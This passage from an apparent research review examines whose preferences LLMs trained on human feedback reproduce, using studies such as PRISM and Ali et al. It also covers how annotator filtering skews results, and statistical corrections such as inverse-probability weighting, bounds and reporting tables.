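*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between simulated users and the people they represent. In the study, 530 of PRISM's original participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment while playing each participant. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but they predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow. They also chose different topics than the real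 participants did and were more influenced by the position of the answers.

Among the real participants, a model fine-tuned on each person's preferences did only slightly better than one fine-tuned on everyone's preferences together, and both clearly beat the generic model. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a varied group of people, not from adapting to each person. The 530 participants were also a selected group, because they were the third or so of the original participants who were still available and willing to take part two years later.

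## Whose preferences the trained model reproduces

Filtering matters most when it changes how a model behaves for people who aren't in the data. A simple way to look for this effect is to ask different groups which finished model they prefer, and a more direct way is to train copies of one model on different groups' ratings. Researchers have also compared trained models' answers with opinion polls to see whose views they resemble.

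### Model rankings in different groups

PRISM's participants rated 21 models in late 2023, all now long out of date. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others when answering the same message, giving more credit for wins over models that also won often. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, balanced across open-ended chats, discussions of personal values and discussions of controversial subjects.

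They then recalculated the ranking for one region at a time. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those from Africa. In the US, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places.

The seven-place moves are based on very few people. The whole dataset has 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa. Even if all 60 Asian participants were in the balanced set, their ranking would include only about eight comparisons between each pair of models, versus 168 in the full ranking. Random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models, so a large move in a sample of 60 could easily be chance.

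Conversation topics also affected the ranking. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects and worse in open-ended chats, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Two groups with the same tastes could therefore rank these models differently if they asked about different things.

A newer study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), has much larger groups. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

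Each of the 22 groups supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, so chance is a smaller problem here than in PRISM. Ranks can still exaggerate small differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to samples like these. But if age matters this much, preference data has a serious problem, because older people are so often missing from it, as they were from Community Alignment's Indian sample.

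### One panel choosing for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a model chosen by a few people would suit everybody else. Ideally they would have trained a new model on each group's feedback, but they had panels choose among the 21 existing models instead. They used the US and UK samples that roughly matched the census, which contain only people who had passed PRISM's screening rules. The test had five steps:

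1. Draw a panel at random. Some panels have 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. Others have 100 people who are all men, all white or all at least 45.
2. Average the panel's ratings of each model's first replies.
3. Choose the model with the highest average and assume that everyone has to use it.
4. Calculate the average rating that the whole sample gave this model, and the averages among people who aren't men, aren't white or are under 45.
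5. Repeat with new panels to find out how often each kind of panel makes a good or bad choice.

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the US, all-male panels also made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size.

Panels of 100 white people chose models that the US sample as a whole rated higher, on average, than the models chosen by representative panels of the same size. However, non-white participants were worse off with the models the all-white panels chose.

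An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a population is 75% white. White people rate model A at 70 and model B at 66 on average, while everyone else rates A at 60 and B at 64. Model A is better for the population on average, by 67.5 to 65.5. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, the results are:

| Panel | Chance of choosing A | Average rating, everyone | Average rating, non-white people |
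|---|---|---|---|
| 100 representative people | 79% | 67.1 | 60.8 |
| 100 white people | 95% | 67.4 | 60.2 |
| 1,000 representative people | 99% | 67.5 | 60.0 |

Model A leads by 4 points among white people but by only 2 in the whole population, so a representative panel of 100 is more likely to miss its lead by chance. A larger representative panel avoids this error and does best for the average person. But it leaves non-white people slightly worse off than either smaller panel does, because the rule always follows the overall average. Including a minority in the panel therefore doesn't guarantee its members a model they like.

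Kirk and colleagues warn that PRISM's samples are too small to represent people on traits the researchers didn't match, so some of the differences between panels could instead be noise.

No model came close to suiting everyone. The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the conversations it appeared in. It faced at most three other models each time, so the share of people who would choose it over all 20 can't be higher than 45%.

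The UK results were similar, as were the results when Kirk and colleagues used people's choices instead of ratings. But the groups also had different conversations, so the test can't separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Kirk and colleagues also didn't train any models. Training can shift a model's behavior gradually, while these panels could only choose among existing models.

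### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from different groups. They recruited people in the US and Germany through Prolific, removed about a quarter for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or showing other signs of careless work, and kept 1,095. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful.

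The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. All participants drew from the same pool of 1,761 responses, which removes the problem of groups choosing different topics.

Ali and colleagues describe men as rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If half of women agree that a response is toxic, the model predicts that about 45% of men will. This table converts all the statistically significant results in the same way:

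| Rating | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Share of first group agreeing, if 50% of second group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotyped | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and white people | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive | Black and white people | 1.58 | 61% |
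| Helpful | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

The abstract gives the conservative difference for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but the paper's detailed results list 27.1% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity.

These seven differences came from 70 comparisons. All seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such result in 70 comparisons, so most of the seven are probably real. The other 63 comparisons, including all five between Germans and Americans, showed no significant difference.

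Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. The sets must have been small, since the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, which also limits the size of the matching white set.

Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white and Black participants' ratings also differed by about 5 points. Each effect appeared only in the quality the ratings measured. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

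This is good evidence that the choice of annotators can change a model even when the prompts, responses and instructions stay the same. It is much weaker evidence that one group's feedback makes a better model, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers. Black and conservative participants had a more generous view of what counts as emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings might satisfy them and still score lower with a judge that applies a different standard. Having members of each group rate the trained models would show whether each group prefers the model trained on its own feedback.

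Ali and colleagues checked the judge against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. That supports using it to detect obvious toxicity, but two experts can't represent all the groups whose standards differ.

### Keeping every rating

The same study also tested ways of handling disagreement. At least two people had rated every response, and on 85% of responses they hadn't all chosen the same point on the scale. Ali and colleagues made five versions of the toxicity data and trained the seven models on each:

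| Version | Approximate number of labels | Fall in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority rating, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority votes and consensus filters discard.

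Some of this advantage could come from having more data, since the full set has about three times as many labels as the majority set. But size can't be the main reason, because the average rating did almost as well with one label per response. The majority rating and the first person's rating also had one label per response, and both did much worse.

The average's success also complicates the explanation based on disagreement, because an average hides disagreement too. Two people who choose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" have the same average as two who choose "neutral". In the two best versions, every person's rating affects the result, whereas a majority vote often ignores most of the ratings. With about three people per response and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. That would explain why the majority rating did only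 slightly better than the first person's rating.

The unanimous set is so small that its poor result is weak evidence about agreement filters in general. Training on 260 randomly chosen responses would have shown how much of the loss came from the set's size. The strict filter removed about 85% of the responses, which shows how much data such a filter can discard when people disagree this often.

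The comparison between rating scales has a similar problem. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale and by 0.198 with two options, but the two-option version also dropped every "neutral" rating. The smaller fall could therefore be due to less data, less detail, or both.

All of these scores measure only the toxicity of the answers, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. A model can become less toxic without more faithfully representing the people who rated it.

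### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, in the country as a whole and in 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the match is

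$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. If a model always picks the first of four answers and a group always picks the second, $W$ is 1 and the match is 0.67.

Base models, which had learned to predict internet text but had no feedback training, best matched moderates and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched people who were liberal, well educated and had high incomes. These are the scores for one of OpenAI's base models and its newest feedback-trained model in the study:

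| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The feedback-trained model was a worse match for every group in the table, including liberals and people with high incomes. It moved toward those two groups only relative to the others, which it matched even less well.

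The model matched everyone worse partly because it was too certain. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and no large group is that united. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers on contentious topics were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates. In the earlier calculation, reinforcement learning similarly exaggerated a 60/40 split among annotators by a large amount.

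The shift wasn't universal. AI21's feedback-trained model still matched roughly the same groups as the base models, and OpenAI's two newest models matched conservatives on religion. The study used only multiple-choice questions, and a model may express different views in ordinary conversation.

A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found nearly the opposite pattern in seven open reward models. Elle had each model score every possible answer to 493 of the poll questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The seven models ranked the 60 groups in similar orders (average rank correlation 0.67), although three came from OpenAssistant and may share much of their training data.

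The two studies tested different kinds of models, so they don't contradict each other. But together they give little support for a general rule that human feedback moves models toward the views of liberal, educated people.

This measure can also mislead. Suppose one group splits 50/50 on a yes/no question and another splits 80/20. A model that has learned nothing and gives both answers equal probability matches the first group perfectly but scores only 0.7 against the second. Base models and reward models could therefore appear to share a group's views simply because the group's answers are more evenly spread. Comparing them with a model that always gives equal probabilities would show how large this effect is.

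### Annotators, instructions and company policy

The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble the labelers it reported for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had college degrees. Almost none of the labelers were over 65, and the models matched people over 65 poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the models learned the labelers' opinions, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or the labelers behind its commercial models. The base models, which had no feedback training, also matched people over 65 poorly, so labelers can't be the only cause.

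Even a full list of annotators wouldn't show whose preferences a model reproduces, because the company also chooses the prompts, writes the instructions and decides which annotators to keep. If it tells annotators to prefer answers that follow the scientific consensus on climate change, liberals and conservatives who comply will produce the same labels. The model will sound more liberal on that subject whoever the annotators are.

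Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, show how hard these influences are to separate. They used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets validated what the user had said, then checked whether people preferred the more validating response:

| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap in points |
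|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties account for some of the difference, because Community Alignment has more pairs in which both responses were equally validating. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. The contrast was sharper when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, with a gap of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

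These datasets differed in both their participants and the task participants were given. Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the request themselves, Chatbot Arena's visitors judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment's annotators compared four responses in a project about diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what kind of judgment the task requires. A model trained on one of these datasets would learn preferences shaped by all three.

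To isolate the annotators' influence, researchers have to hold everything else fixed, as Ali and colleagues did. The effects they found were modest compared with those of some technical choices. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020. That difference is about four times the effect of using women's ratings instead of men's, though it comes from a larger dataset.

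### Differences within groups

People in the same demographic group often disagree. Ali and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well members of each group agreed on toxicity. Alpha was 0.38 for both men and women, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for white people and 0.44 for Black people. A model trained on women's preferences therefore learns from women who often disagreed with each other.

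A clear difference between two groups can also be small compared with the variation within each group. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer response A. Two people from the same group will disagree 48% of the time, and two people from different groups 52% of the time. The gap between men and women in rating responses as toxic is smaller still. If 50% of women and 45% of men call a response toxic, a woman and a man will disagree about it as often as two women will.

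In the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues found sets of nearly identical prompts from people with different backgrounds, including one set on whether God exists, written by seven religious and seven non-religious people. Participants' preferences still differed when they asked essentially the same question.

Demographic balance therefore doesn't guarantee that a sample's views are representative. A sample can have the right number of people from every group and still contain unusual members of each one, such as people who enjoy testing chatbots. Removing inconsistent annotators can then shift the sample's views further, as it did with the harm ratings, while barely changing its demographics.

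A model can match the overall population and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that half of the population chooses A.

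Demographic information is still worth collecting. Petrova and colleagues could find the large difference between age groups only because they had recruited enough older people, and a single overall average would hide the reversal in Wu and Bodhwani's example. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check results for each part of it, without assuming that everyone with the same label shares one view. Dividing people into finer groups can reveal more, but it leaves fewer people in each group. A ranking based on PRISM's 60 Asian participants is already too uncertain to support much of a conclusion about Asia, and rankings for subgroups of those participants divided by age or religion would be even less reliable.

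## Correcting for filtering and reporting it

Researchers can sometimes undo a filter's effect on an average if they know how likely the filter was to keep each kind of person. The standard method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each retained person a weight of one divided by their chance of being kept. A person with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten people because they represent themselves and nine similar people whom the filter dropped.

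### Weighting the people who remain

Take an invented sample of 1,000 users with the same mix as before. Short-history users number 800 and gain 1 point from personalization, while the 200 long-history users gain 6, so the true average is 2.0. A filter keeps 80 short-history users and all 200 long-history users, whose average is 4.6. The short-history users each get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. With $y$ for each user's gain and $w$ for the weight, the weighted average is

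$$\frac{\sum wy}{\sum w}=\frac{80\times 10\times 1+200\times 1\times 6}{80\times 10+200\times 1}=\frac{2000}{1000}=2.0.$$

The corrected average is less precise, because it depends heavily on 80 people. The effective sample size measures this loss, using a formula that *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{1000^2}{80\times 10^2+200\times 1^2}\approx 122.$$

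The 280 users therefore give about as much precision as 122 equally weighted users would. This approximation accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights, not for any remaining bias.

A team that applied the filter itself can calculate the weights by counting the people in each group before and after filtering. To correct for recruitment, it needs outside figures such as a census. Each group's weight is then its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If the census gives only separate totals for age, sex and education, researchers can use raking, which adjusts the weights to one trait after another until all the totals match.

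A sample that is balanced on single traits can still need heavy weighting. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, scored seven rounds of a global survey about AI, each with about 1,000 people, against the world population, with 1 being a perfect match. The survey averaged 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 on the combination of country, gender and age, where the best possible score for a sample that size is about 0.79. They warn that weights can't correct for groups with no respondents, and that very large weights make results sensitive to a few unusual people.

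### Weighting the training data

Weights can also change what a model learns. In their simulation with tweets, Eckman and colleagues started with six labels per tweet from the less sensitive half of the population and three from the more sensitive half, then duplicated the three to match. The classifier's probabilities became almost as accurate as with a representative set of annotators. Duplication didn't help with hate speech overall, though it showed some promise on tweets that split annotators almost evenly. The simulation was a favorable test because the two groups accounted for all the differences in judgment. In practice, weights reduce bias only if the traits used to compute them are related to the labels.

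Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried weighting on PRISM using a lottery that draws panels of 145 participants who roughly match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. People from groups that are scarce in PRISM have a higher chance of being drawn. They trained one model on a single panel's choices and another on the choices of all 1,394 participants, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. These weights are not inverted, because the lottery corrects the sample instead of skewing it.

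An LLM judge then compared the models' answers using 75 principles drawn from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 Americans. The weighted model won 52% of comparisons against a model trained on unweighted data, and the panel model won 62%. Better representation can't explain why the small balanced panel did better than weighting, because the two methods have the same training objective when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel model may have benefited from the particular people drawn, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data, although it stayed ahead when Sana and colleagues trained it for fewer steps. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study. The weighted model's small advantage is also hard to interpret, because its training counted each person equally before applying the weights, while the unweighted training gave more influence to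 people with more comparisons.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) say in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, that machine-learning researchers typically don't correct unrepresentative samples. One obstacle is that only about three people label each item, too few to represent a population.

### When the filter removes a whole group

A strict history threshold removes every user with a shorter history, so their chance of being kept is zero and no weight can recover them. The 200 remaining users gain 6 points on average, but their data provide no evidence about the gain for the other 800.

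Researchers can still calculate the range of possible answers. If the missing users' average gain is somewhere between −2 and 6, the gain for the whole population lies between

$$0.2\times 6+0.8\times(-2)=-0.4\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times 6+0.8\times 6=6.$$

The data are therefore compatible with a small average loss. Testing more long-history users wouldn't narrow the range, because its width depends only on the share of people missing and the limits assumed for them.

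*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) applies this reasoning to polls, with a formula that Dominitz and Manski derived in 2017. If a fraction $p$ of the population would respond and $N$ people have done so, the worst-case typical error in a yes/no percentage is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p^2}{N}+(1-p)^2}.$$

This assumes the researcher reports the middle of the possible range. With 10% of people missing, the error is 5.9 percentage points with 200 respondents and still 5.0 with 20,000. The usual standard error, which ignores the missing people, falls from 3.5 points to 0.35.

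Bounds like these can be too wide to be useful. US election polls often have response rates below 2%, so almost any result is possible if we know nothing about nonrespondents. Pollsters assume that nonrespondents have the same preferences as respondents, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the resulting precision "incredible certitude".

Testing a small random sample of the excluded users can give a more precise estimate than the bounds. If researchers test 50 of the 800 short-history users, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, they can estimate that group's average gain to within about 1.4 points and the population's to within about 1.1, compared with 3.2 points either side using the bounds alone.

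### When selection depends on something unrecorded

Weighting can also fail when some people from every group remain. In the example, suppose half the short-history users gain 3 points and half lose 1, so their average is still 1. People who disliked the personalized answers were less likely to finish the study, so the 80 who remain include 60 who gained and 20 who lost. Their average is 2, and the weighted result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. This is much closer to the correct value of 2.0 than the unweighted average of 4.9, but it is still too high. The effective sample size is still 122, so it can't be used to detect this error.

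Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar problem in a survey of 60,000 people from the 2024 US presidential election. The organizers had matched respondents to American adults on traits such as gender and race, but before weighting, the sample still had too few Trump voters. For each state, Chooi calculated how many randomly chosen people would have estimated Trump's vote share equally well. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22. The largest, from Texas, was equivalent to 19. These figures are much lower than Kish's formula would give because they include bias as well as lost precision.

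Weighting by demographics may not correct the bias from filtering. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Chooi got better results by assuming that the bias would be the same as in 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. This worked because the bias had changed little. A preference project could also reuse an earlier estimate of bias, but only if someone had already compared its annotators with the target population, and it would have no later election result to check the correction against.

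Feedback from chatbot users has the same weakness. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) considers systems in which users rate only a few percent of answers, and dissatisfied users rate more often. Its basic method estimates quality within each topic, then weights topics by their share of all conversations. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but it assumes that within a topic users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. A more complex version relaxes that assumption.

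Indirect signals of preference, such as whether someone copies a response, have the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are.

### Testing the people a filter would remove

Collecting the missing results is safer than estimating them. Researchers can draw a random test sample before filtering and report its score next to the filtered one. In recommender systems, testing on unpruned data changed which algorithms looked best. A random sample of 280 of the 1,000 invented users would include about 224 with short histories and 56 with long ones, and would need no weights, but the result for heavy users would be less precise. The unfiltered set also includes the random clicks and questions with obvious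 answers that filtering removes, which is a good reason to report both scores. Researchers would also need a new question to test users who have only one record.

Reporting results by history length lets readers apply them to other populations. If half of a company's users have long histories, the invented results imply an average gain of 3.5 points. Researchers can also choose how many people to test in each group. Testing 140 people from each and weighting the results to the true 80/20 mix gives an effective sample size of about 206, compared with 122 for the filter's groups of 80 and 200. But each group has to be large enough to measure, and dividing users into many activity levels quickly makes the results noisy.

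Researchers can average over users as well as over records without collecting new data. The two averages could differ in data such as Community Alignment, where Zhang and colleagues found that some annotators did far more than the rest. An average over records describes the typical request, which matters to a company paying for each answer. Averaging over users instead describes the typical person, but the result is noisier because someone with one record counts as much as someone with a hundred.

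If a product gives the ordinary model to users who can't be given a personalized one, their gain can be scored as zero. In the example where the filter removed all 800 short-history users, the average gain across everyone is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, rather than a range from −0.4 to 6. This is valid only if the product does switch to the ordinary model. If it tries to personalize from a single record, it may do harm, as two methods did in LINEUP's news test.

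### Preserving disagreement in the data

Releasing individual labels along with the combined label lets other researchers undo or change an agreement filter. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend this and note that HelpSteer2, which at first contained only average ratings, now includes individual ones. The release should also include the labels the filter removed, and an anonymous number for each annotator so that others can test rules that exclude annotators entirely. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a combination of age, location and religion can identify someone even without a name.

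Repeated items help separate noise from disagreement without removing anyone. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators chose response A nine times in ten, and the other 30% chose B nine times in ten. An annotator shown the same item twice gives different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 45% of the time. If everyone had the same preference and the same amount of noise, these two figures would be equal, so the 27-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. If annotators remember their first answers, they will look too consistent and the gap will be too large. Repeats also take up time that annotators could have spent on new items.

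### What documentation standards ask for

Dataset makers already have several standards for describing their annotators. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which describe why a language dataset's makers chose its texts, which varieties of language it contains, and the demographics of its speakers and annotators. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is a list of questions about how a team designed the task, selected annotators, chose a platform, analyzed the labels and planned their release.

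*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, includes answers to similar questions. Its annotators were university-affiliated volunteers aged 18 to 50, balanced by gender, and the paper acknowledges that they don't represent everyone video analysis might affect. Readers can learn from such answers whom a result covers, but not how much it would change with different annotators.

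Many papers omit even this information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The table shows the share of tasks for which the papers reported each detail:

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where annotators came from | 87% | 92% |
| Annotator training | 13% | 21% |
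| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Filtering after annotation | 28% | 24% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures in the first row are high because a paper that said only "crowdworkers" would count. The filtering figures are ambiguous, because a paper that used no filter looks the same as one that used a filter but didn't report it. Only about 13% of the tasks involved comparisons or preferences, so the audit describes the wider field rather than preference data in particular. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear increase in reporting when a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

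The closest audit of AI companies' preference data is *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which covers the public documentation for six model families from five companies. Nearly all the details about hiring and screening came from early projects, namely InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2. In the documents for Gemma and Qwen, Google and Alibaba didn't disclose how they hired annotators or whether they filtered preference data. Meta did disclose that, for Llama 3, it dropped pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. The audit ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

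### A table for reporting filters

A short table can show both whom each filter removed and what difference it made. This one extends the invented example with 50 people who answered at random, whose average gain was zero, and with a final filter that keeps 40 short-history and 170 long-history users:

| Stage | People before | People after | Reason | Average gain before | Average gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
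| Recruitment | Unknown | 1,050 | The project used one platform | Unknown | 1.9 |
| Attention checks | 1,050 | 1,000 | Random answers express no preference | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| History rule | 1,000 | 280 | Methods work best with many records | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Contested questions | 280 | 210 | Other questions can't reveal personal taste | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The table shows readers that the history rule caused most of the increase and the attention checks barely mattered, so they can accept one filter and reject another. Without it, they would see only a gain of 5.0 points among 210 people. The rows should follow the order in which the team applied the filters, because a filter's effect can depend on its place in that order.

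To fill in the last two columns, researchers have to score people before dropping them. If they can't, they can give bounds or a fallback score. Filters on training data take more compute to check, because researchers have to train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison. A team without the compute for this can at least report how the filter changed the labels, for example by giving the share of items whose majority choice flipped.
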